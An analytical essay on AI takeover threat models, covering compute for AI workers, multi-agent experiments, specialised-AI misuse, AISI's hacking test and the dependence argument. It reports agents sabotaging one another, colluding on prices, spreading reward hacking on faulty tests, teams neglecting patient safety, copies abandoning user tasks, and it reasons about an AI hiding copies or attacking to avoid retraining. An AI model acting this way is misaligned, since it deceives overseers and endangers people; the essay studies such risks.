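Such a period would probably be short. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a system that cost a hundred times too much would become affordable in less than two years. Ord explains that developers can also have a model reason at length through many problems, then train a new model to reach the same answers more directly, so they pay for the extra reasoning once and every later copy benefits.

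Reasoning models have not turned out to be more expensive than people on the tasks they can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, gives the example of an hour of debugging, for which a software engineer might charge $50 to $100, while GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 if it could do the task at all. The first AI that can do everything a skilled remote worker does might still be expensive, because the hardest tasks may need the most thinking.

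### How many AI workers existing chips could support

In the same article, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips for about 7 million "digital workers", counting only work that AI could already do. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on reports about OpenAI's hardware and the number of ChatGPT messages. It then used two methods to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal the thinking of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, so by that measure its output would equal the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. The figure of 7 million combines the two methods.

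A third method assumes that each AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, which Epoch AI puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second. On that assumption, OpenAI's chips would support only about 100,000 workers. Estimates for the same chips thus differ by a factor of 70, which shows how little anyone knows about how much work a given amount of computing can do.

The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips in the world in early 2026 could run 6.8 million AI workers at once. It assumes that each worker produces 100 tokens a second and that 60% of the chips run models for users. The estimate agrees with Epoch AI's partly by luck, since Epoch AI's covers only a single company. AI workers could run around the clock rather than 40 hours a week, so the same chips could do the weekly work of about four times as many people.

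More recent data on chips suggest that the worldwide number is higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Their totals add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. The October estimate implied about 15 workers per H100, so the five companies could run around 90 million AI workers if they stopped training and research and used every chip for this purpose, with the same enormous uncertainty.

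Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) allows another check. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. At the blog's rate of 100 tokens a second per worker, that would be enough for 5 million to 200 million AI workers at once. The low end applies to requests that include a lot of earlier material, as agents' requests often do.

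Existing hardware could probably support between several million and a few hundred million AI workers. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only about one for every 700 people of working age. A human-level AI running on one company's chips would therefore be heavily outnumbered at first. But Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. If that continued, 7 million workers would become 300 million in about three years. However, people already use most of this capacity for other things, and their demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year.

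Large numbers of human-level AIs may also matter more for research than for fighting people. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI laboratories at roughly 10,000, so even a few hundred thousand human-level AIs would be a very large research workforce. They might make themselves superhuman, in which case the argument from numbers would become an argument about superintelligence.

### What copies add besides number, and what they share

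Copies have advantages that the same number of people would lack. They do not sleep or take weekends, which *Counting AGIs* counts as a threefold advantage over people who work eight hours a day. They can also work faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected in 2024 that a developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much work as 50 million people, if they never had to wait for anything. But a faster copy produces more tokens, so an estimate based on tokens already includes this speed, and multiplying it by 50 would count the speed twice.

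Speed also varies with the task. In early 2026, agents that used ordinary office software by clicking through menus took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people, according to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*. The same agents could write code far faster than a programmer. A takeover would involve both kinds of work, and much of it would depend on people and machines that respond at their own pace.

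The biggest advantage of AIs over a human workforce may be shared learning. If a developer trains a model on what millions of copies have learned at work, every new copy starts with all of that experience, whereas a surgeon cannot quickly pass on twenty years of experience to a student. Epoch AI thinks this could let AI systems pick up missing skills very quickly.

Copies also share their mistakes, whereas a human workforce of the same size would include people who tried a different approach. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found, in experiments with groups of Claude models, that agents in similar situations made very similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a limited computer system all tried to get ahead by sending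 requests as fast as they could. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

This uniformity would both help and hurt a population of AIs in a conflict. The copies might all reach the same plan without discussion. But a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest, and defenders could study a single copy to learn about all of them. The copies would also depend on the same few companies for hardware. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At first, these companies could therefore switch off most of the copies of any one model.

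### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs cooperating with one another against people. Identical copies would not necessarily do so, even though they have the same weights, because an AI agent's behavior also depends on its task, and two copies can have tasks that conflict.

Anthropic researchers asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the other two. Copies of every model tested quickly mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one copy locked the others out or never ended. The newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, although some copies used force first.

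Agents with opposed interests cooperated much more readily when they gained from it. In a pricing game, three to eight agents played competing shops, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices by watching the public listings.

Cooperating well also takes skill, and Anthropic found that agents often lack it. In one test, four agents had to choose between two options, and each knew something the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%, because they tended to settle on whatever most members already believed. A conspiracy would face the same problem if important facts were scattered among thousands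 of members. But developers have commercial reasons to solve it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that they will train models specifically for teamwork, whereas many earlier systems relied on elaborate prompts.

Copies can also act alike because bad behaviour spreads among them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, registering each design and its predictions beforehand. The agents worked on programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. They were instructed not to write code that merely fooled the test, and to report any task that was impossible.

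Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected the cheats, as it did for 171 of 172, 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings posted by honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, the share of cheaters was 12% with warnings and 30% without.

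Each agent was trying to get its own work through an automatic check, and copied a method that had worked for another agent. The agents did not plan a revolt, and none tried to gain power or resist people. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A revolt would require a common aim that the agents kept from one task to the next.

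Cheating also spread more readily among some models than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Still, the experiments support a weaker version of Karnofsky's premise. Models that usually follow a rule when alone can break it together, without a leader or an agreement, once they see one another's work.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a different weakness in groups. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

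The teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so the gap did not simply grow with ability.

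Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each group member to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it when they did notice. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Making one agent responsible for safety and adding a written safety specification brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

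These agents were cooperating on an assignment from people, and no one gave them a reason to oppose it. Their failure was closer to neglect than to rebellion. The same weakness would, if anything, make a revolt harder, because a plot is unlikely to succeed if every member leaves the awkward part to someone else. But plotters could also fix this weakness by putting one agent in charge. Neglect could still cause serious harm if many teams of AIs ran hospitals or power grids and none of them checked the whole system.

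### Rival states, rival AIs and warning signs

One objection is that many governments and companies will have AI, so they would keep one another in check. An AI population that rebelled in one country would face the armies of the others, and probably their AIs as well. Karnofsky thinks this is a good answer to many frightening stories about new military technology. But he does not think it helps if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to work together. It would then matter little who owned each AI, and the outcome would depend on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of people.

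His reply is right if its condition holds, but the objection is that it might not. AIs from different developers might have different goals, and an AI that expected to lose influence under a rival's rule would have a reason to side with people even if it cared nothing for them. Anthropic's experiments partly support each side. Three copies of one model fought over a single program, which suggests that AIs given opposing instructions by rival governments could fight over much more. But the agents in the pricing game colluded even though they worked for competing shops. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the three copies held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. Agents that settle disputes this way could be easy to work with but unreliable when told to fight for one side.

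All of those groups consisted of copies of a single model or of close relatives from one company. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the balance-of-power objection, which concerns AIs from rival developers with different training. That objection would be fairly strong if each major power relied on its own models, but much weaker if most of the world used copies of the same two or three, since a shared flaw could then appear on every side. Rivalry might also increase the danger before any revolt began, because a government that feared falling behind could give its AIs more weapons and less supervision than it would otherwise think wise.

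Others expect people to see the danger coming and stop it. Karnofsky agrees that there would probably be warning signs, such as AIs caught stealing or lying, but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, where discontented people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on their government but quickly join a revolt when they see a real chance of winning. AIs that planned ahead might likewise behave well until enough of them could act together. In an appendix, he argues that a large, coordinated population of AIs could probably find ways to keep running where people couldn't shut them down.

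Developers have an advantage over AIs that no government has over its citizens. They can run the same model through thousands of invented situations, including ones in which a revolt seems likely to succeed, and see what it does. They can also retrain or withdraw every copy after one misbehaves, whereas a government that arrests one rebel does not change the minds of the others. This makes early warnings more useful than Karnofsky's comparison suggests, at least while the developer still controls the hardware and the model cannot tell a test from a real situation.

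But the tests would have to include groups of agents. A developer that had tested gpt-5.6-luna only in isolation would have seen it cheat in 7% of cases and might have thought it fairly trustworthy. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluators let agents see how other agents' work was graded.

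## The view that specialised AI is dangerous enough

An AI that set out to overthrow humanity would need many skills, including planning, deception and persuasion. Some writers think a much more limited system could cause a catastrophe. It would need only one dangerous ability that people could misuse, or a position where its mistakes could do great harm. It could be bad at everything else and have no aims of its own.

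*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sets out this view in detail and sorts the risks into four causes. In malicious use, people use AI to harm others on purpose. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or to let them make decisions. Organisational risks are accidents, leaks and thefts at the companies that build or use AI. The fourth cause is rogue AI, which pursues goals against people's wishes, but the other three could lead to a catastrophe without it.

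### Misuse

In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world but lacked the means. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could give such groups the expertise they lack. If thousands of people have a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause a disaster, and that person need not be malicious. A research team hoping to save lives might release a powerful biology model that every other team thought too risky, and nobody could then take it back.

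A dangerous AI could be very narrow. In 2022, researchers altered a program for designing medicines so that it looked for toxic molecules, and within six hours it generated 40,000 candidates. The program could do little else. It produced only a list, so someone would still have had to make the chemicals and use them.

By late 2026, misuse was easiest to see in computer attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), expects AI to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but not to change their goals much. The agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Victims recognising AI more often may explain part of the rise.

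One attack hit the British ministry that pays pensions and benefits, and some of its services were still offline a week later. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it "AI-enabled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. In the same week, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence agency MI6, warned that rogue actors might use AI to develop weapons or attack critical infrastructure. The attacks so far have been expensive and disruptive, but people have recovered or are recovering.

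### Accidents and shared faults

A system can also do great harm by mistake if people rely on it in the wrong place. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The computer was not intelligent, but its alarm could have led to a nuclear war. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a similar story from 1962, when the naval officer Vasili Arkhipov talked a Soviet submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Both men had time to doubt, but an army might lose that time if it let AI choose its responses because a rival's AI reacted faster than any officer could.

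The Chernobyl and *Challenger* disasters showed that skill and good intentions don't reliably prevent accidents. An AI system's behaviour can also change after the people responsible have approved it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update the model behind a power company's AI tool without triggering the company's usual checks. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, the US energy regulator found in its 2026 audits of critical infrastructure that some systems, including AI tools, could do more than earlier reviews had assessed.

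Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures may no longer be isolated if essential institutions all depend on the same models. Suppose that ten power companies use AI to run their grids, and that each AI has a 1% chance of failing badly on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in 10²⁰. If all ten companies use the same model and the fault lies in the model, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same, but a country can cope with one failed grid by drawing power from neighbouring grids, which it can't do if those have failed too.

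Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. Most of the machines were working again within about a week. Engineers can reverse a bad update, but a shared fault in AI could be harder to find because they may not know why a model has begun to make bad decisions. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of Claude made nearly identical choices, which suggests that such faults would appear in many places at once.

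### Thinking and acting

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, draws a more radical conclusion in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He divides every threat into a central system, which thinks, and the peripheral systems through which it acts on the world. Peripheral systems include weapons, laboratories and power grids, as well as words, since a speech can start a war. A superintelligence without any peripheral system could do no harm.

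Something can be very dangerous without being smarter than people. An asteroid has no intelligence but can cause a mass extinction. Joseph Stalin had an ordinary human brain, but he controlled the Soviet security services, which killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos remarks that someone with the same brain could not have done this in Switzerland.

Sotos therefore thinks that researchers worry about the wrong half of the problem. A superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would at first have only the peripheral systems that people had already built. Malicious people can use those systems too, with the help of specialised software, which he calls savants. He worries most about biotechnology, because it needs no heavy industry and many scientists understand it. He also argues that defence is harder than attack, since defenders must prepare for every threat while an attacker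 chooses one.

He adds that savant software for biology must come before superintelligence, which by definition excels at biology along with nearly everything else. This does not quite follow, because the definition implies only that such software will exist by the time a superintelligence does. If a company built a superintelligence quickly and in secret, malicious people might never have the specialised tool before the superintelligence existed.

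### How much one more actor matters

Sotos supports his conclusion with a formula. Suppose that N people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any year. One person refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. If they all act independently, civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime T, the time by which civilisation has an even chance of having ended:

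T = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P)).

With 3,000 such people and a P of one in a million, T is 231 years, and adding one more person shortens it by only 28 days. With 30,000 people, T is 23 years, and one more person shortens it by less than seven hours, because the reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of N. If a superintelligence were just one more actor of the same kind, its arrival would barely shorten T.

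But there is no reason to give a superintelligence the same P as a molecular biologist, and Sotos himself tries a much higher one. Experts surveyed in 2008 put the chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5%. To be generous to those who fear it, he applies that 5% to every single year. With S for the AI's yearly probability, the median becomes

T = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P) + ln(1 − S)).

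For 3,000 people and an S of 0.05, the median falls from 231 years to about 13. The chance that civilisation ends within 20 years rises from 6% to 66%. The effect is smaller if more people are already able to end civilisation:

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime without the AI | Median lifetime with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years |
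| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

Sotos replies that an AI this murderous would be equivalent to 50,000 more people who could end civilisation, and that this many people will probably gain that ability before anyone builds such an AI. His conclusion therefore depends on people already being extremely dangerous, or soon becoming so. A superintelligence would then add little danger because civilisation would already be very unsafe.

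People are probably not that dangerous. The 180,000 in the last row of the table are scientists who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had posed a one-in-a-million risk every year since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a one in seven chance of lasting until 2026. Its survival suggests that the real risk is lower, although this evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be doing the calculation if civilisation had ended. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people can create new pathogens, but creating a pathogen falls far short of ending civilisation.

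Assuming that actors are independent could also make the estimated risk too high or too low. In the extreme case where the 3,000 people always act together or not at all, the yearly chance that any of them ends civilisation is one in a million instead of three in a thousand, and the median lifetime rises to about 690,000 years. But people who rely on the same technology can all become more dangerous at once. If a new AI model made each of the 3,000 ten times as likely to succeed, the median would drop from 231 years to 23.

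Such a change could come from a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove its safeguards and no company can withdraw it. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber tests. It found a smaller gap in later tests, but warned that downloadable models might take longer to match the most recent advances.

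The formula also counts AI as a single actor, which is a poor fit. One model could help thousands of people to attack, which would raise P for all of them, or help governments to detect attacks and develop vaccines, which would lower it. These objections weaken the claim in Sotos's title more than his practical advice. Securing laboratories, weapons and power grids would help against human attackers now. It would also help against a superintelligence for at least a while, because even a brilliant plan may require equipment that does not yet exist.

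### The UK's test of AI hackers

In December 2026, AISI published evidence that AI has become very good at one dangerous activity, hacking into secure networks. It simulated the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network had strong security and no deliberate way in, and an AI agent had to take control of the research systems without human help. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reported 12 completed runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 with GPT-6 Astra.

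The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI took five months to design, build and secure the test. In April, the best model it had tested broke into a small, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations also use cloud services. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result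 does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

AISI nevertheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better software tools, a larger budget or a human partner might have made the models more effective. The human partner matters most for misuse, because a criminal using such a model could help it whenever it got stuck. Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

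GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, unlike a chess program, but it is not superior at everything, even within cybersecurity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a harder set of tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. These results support the claim that an AI can gain a dangerous ability well before it is generally superior to people.

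OpenAI's safety rules are based on the same idea. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general instruction, regardless of its skill at anything else. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it strengthened the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI also monitors accounts that it considers risky.

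### Ability, autonomy, access and authority

The model that AISI tested differs from the public version mostly in what people allow each to do. Four factors determine an AI's effective power. Ability is how well it performs a task. Autonomy is how far it can get without a person directing each step. Access is what it can reach, such as a database or a laboratory machine. Authority is how far people let its decisions take effect without checking them.

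| System | Ability | Autonomy | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program | Superhuman at one game | High within the game | A chessboard | None |
| The drug program altered in 2022 | Strong at proposing molecules | Low | Chemical data | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test | Strong at breaking into networks | High | A simulated network | None |
| A missile-warning computer | Low | Low | Sensors and an alarm | As much as commanders give it |

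Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the factors together, because people can supply whatever a system lacks. A zero for one factor therefore doesn't mean there is no danger. A terrorist who uses a biology program does the planning and owns the laboratory, so the program needs no autonomy and no access to equipment. However, the terrorist can attract the attention of the police by buying supplies and recruiting helpers.

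One factor can also produce another. An AI that is good at hacking can use it to gain access, and a persuasive one may talk people into giving it authority. AISI's result is therefore more worrying than an equally impressive result in mathematics would be. The limits on access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would contain an AI that is brilliant at mathematics much more easily than one that is brilliant at hacking.

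An AI often needs no special ability to gain authority. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that AI will not need to plot for influence if people freely give it that influence. Competition discourages companies from limiting an AI's access. It also discourages companies and armies from paying people to check the AI's decisions, even when they would all be safer if everyone did so.

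### From mass harm to extinction or takeover

There is a good case that specialised AI could contribute to mass harm. People have killed millions with far less help, and a fault in a widely used system could spread around the world in hours. But this does not show that specialised AI could cause extinction. Sotos mentions a geneticist who thought that a well-funded expert could kill 95% of humankind, but even that would leave about 400 million people alive. Sotos counts the collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone survives, so his median lifetimes are not forecasts of extinction. Researchers at the RAND Corporation looked for ways AI could kill everyone and found that it would be extremely difficult, though they could not rule it out.

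A takeover by specialised AI is even less plausible. A system that only designs molecules or finds flaws in software has no plan for governing the world and could not carry one out. A small group of people might seize power by using specialised AI for surveillance and warfare. That could be terrible for everyone else, but people would still be in charge, and their rule would be permanent only if the regime outlasted its founders and survived every later revolt.

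Gradual disempowerment is easier to imagine with limited systems because it doesn't require the AI to have a plan. A system without goals would not resist if people wanted to take back the decisions they had delegated. But people might still fail to take them back if nobody remembered how to do the work, or if every country feared falling behind the others.

However, the dependence argument gives little reason to rule out misuse and accidents, because it applies only to an AI that seeks to keep operating. A faulty program may have no such aim, and a cult that wants the world to end would not care if its AI stopped working too.

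## The view that AI cannot afford to lose people

According to the dependence argument, even a misaligned, highly capable AI that was willing to kill would spare humanity, because it would need people to keep it running. Its proponents add that AI could become independent only slowly and visibly, which would give people many chances to intervene.

### Why killing everyone would be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger objects that this doesn't describe how the AI would win, since both sides can lose a conflict.

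Heninger considers an AI with long-term goals, which it can pursue only while it runs. It runs on chips that need electricity and wear out within several years. People operate the power plants, replace broken parts, and make the parts and the chips. If everyone died, the grid and the factories would stop, and so would the AI.

Chips would be especially hard to replace. Making the most advanced ones depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, spread around the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. An AI that had read everything published about chipmaking might still not know how an experienced technician gets an unreliable machine to work.

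Techno-Science's *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?* compares AI on Earth to an astronaut in space, who needs equipment to supply air, water and warmth. Robots could maintain the power plants and factories that AI needs, but they contain chips too, so they would depend on the factories they were maintaining. A very strong solar storm, like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859, might stop the plants, factories and robots all at once, leaving no machine able to restart the others.

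Techno-Science cites an estimate that the chance of a comparable storm in any ten years is between 3% and 10.3%, and concludes that a worldwide blackout is almost certain within several centuries. That conclusion is too strong, because those rates put the chance of at least one such storm in 300 years between 60% and 96%, and a storm might not shut down everything. An AI could also prepare by shielding spare equipment. But human bodies do not run on electricity, so an AI that planned far ahead might want to keep some people as insurance even after robots could do their jobs.

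### Could an AI learn to do without people first?

Heninger considers the reply that a very intelligent AI could work out how to run the whole supply chain by itself. Perhaps it could, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce the risk without removing it, because most people have good hands and still need a long time to learn a trade.

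A simple calculation shows why the risk could be large. Suppose that keeping AI supplied with chips and power takes 1,000 separate tasks, and that an AI has a 99.9% chance of managing each one without practice. If the tasks are independent, its chance of managing them all is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

These numbers are invented, but an AI could clearly be excellent at each task and still have good reason to doubt that it would succeed at all of them. However, the calculation assumes that the AI gets only one attempt at each task. Existing chips would keep working for a while after people died, and an AI with enough robots, electricity and spare parts could use that time to retry the tasks it failed. The strength of Heninger's argument therefore depends on how long the AI could last without people.

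The AI could also practise managing without people before it attacked. Heninger replies that people would notice this far more easily than they would notice an AI pretending to share its developers' values, because a chip factory or a private power grid is difficult to hide.

This is a good reply if the AI has to practise in secret, but it may not have to. Companies already want machines to run factories and power stations because automation saves money. An AI could practise by doing what its customers asked, and people who saw it running a factory would think it was doing its job.

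The AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to keep working until it had learned what they know. Heninger thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the AI would need the cooperation of every relevant worker, across many countries and political views. But workers do not have to support the aims of whoever benefits from their work, or even know who that is. Someone who polishes lenses for chipmaking machines does it for a wage. An AI that kept the economy running would have most of the cooperation it needed without having to persuade anyone.

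A commenter on Heninger's essay complained that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. The commenter agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many more. The criticism seems fair, because Heninger gives a strong reason to doubt that an AI with long-term goals would kill everyone while the economy is anything like today's, but much less reason to think it never would.

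### An AI that is not afraid to die

Heninger's argument assumes that the risk of dying would deter an AI, which is true only if the AI wants to survive and understands what would kill it. He concedes that an AI might have no long-term goals and so might not care about its future. But he thinks such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) likewise treats survival as useful to an AI only when it helps with another goal. A chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to avoid being switched off during the game, but not after it. An AI with a task to finish by Friday would need the power stations only until Friday. It would probably have no reason to attack humanity, but if its task were very destructive, fear of what came afterwards would not restrain it.

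Mistakes are another exception. An AI might overestimate its ability to run a power grid, or start a war that it expected to stay small. Needing people also would not deter an AI that served a doomsday cult. Heninger notes that some people commit murder-suicide and thinks this danger deserves attention. It worries him less than intelligent beings that kill to gain power.

He also gives less attention to an AI with little to lose. His argument compares a reckless attack with a secure future, but a misaligned AI may expect its developers to discover its goals and retrain it. If it cares only about those goals, it does better by attacking whenever killing everyone now gives it a higher chance of achieving them than continuing to cooperate, even if both chances are tiny. If the chances were 5% and 1%, it would attack although it would probably destroy itself. It might have better options, such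 as hiding copies of itself, but its need for people would deter it less if it expected to be retrained than if its future were secure.

A different version of the dependence argument avoids these problems because it concerns what an AI could do. Koçak and colleagues found only one speaker in the Lex Fridman interviews who made it. The speaker expected superintelligence to arrive before AI that can maintain and reproduce itself. If civilisation then collapsed, the AI would die out while some people survived. Even a suicidal AI would stop working before it had found the last survivors. But this reasoning rules out only human extinction, since an AI could still kill billions of people and bring down civilisation before it stopped.

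### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of society with survivors as extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong.

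The researchers considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet, and reached a different conclusion about each:

| Scenario | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction, because people are too numerous and too spread out |
| Engineered diseases | Extinction is possible in principle, but an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
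| Deliberate heating of the planet | A real extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it |

The team found that these scenarios could lead to extinction only if someone or something intended it and overcame major obstacles.

Simple arithmetic shows how demanding extinction is. If a disease kills a fraction f of N people, the number who survive is

S = N(1 − f).

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 alive. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, the disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. These figures assume that everyone catches it, but people in isolated places might not.

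But the 820,000 survivors would be scattered over every continent and could struggle to form communities large enough to last. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), also warns that such a reduced population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could remain high even if many people survived the first.

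Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice what it is doing
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

If an AI lacked any of them, its attempt would fail. The need to operate without maintainers restates the dependence argument as a limit on what an AI can do. After most people had died, an AI would still have to deal with the rest, and by then, in the report's words, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down".

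This reasoning fits the disease scenario better than the heating one. A changed climate could keep killing people long after the AI that changed it stopped working. The Sociable's account of the heating scenario lists three minimum capabilities, and surviving without people is not among them. The team's general conclusion that all four capabilities are necessary is therefore less well supported than its conclusion about diseases.

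### What the RAND study leaves open

Vermeer has since become more dismissive of extinction forecasts. In the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he is quoted calling them prophecies because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The column uses the RAND study to argue that AI is not about to wipe people out.

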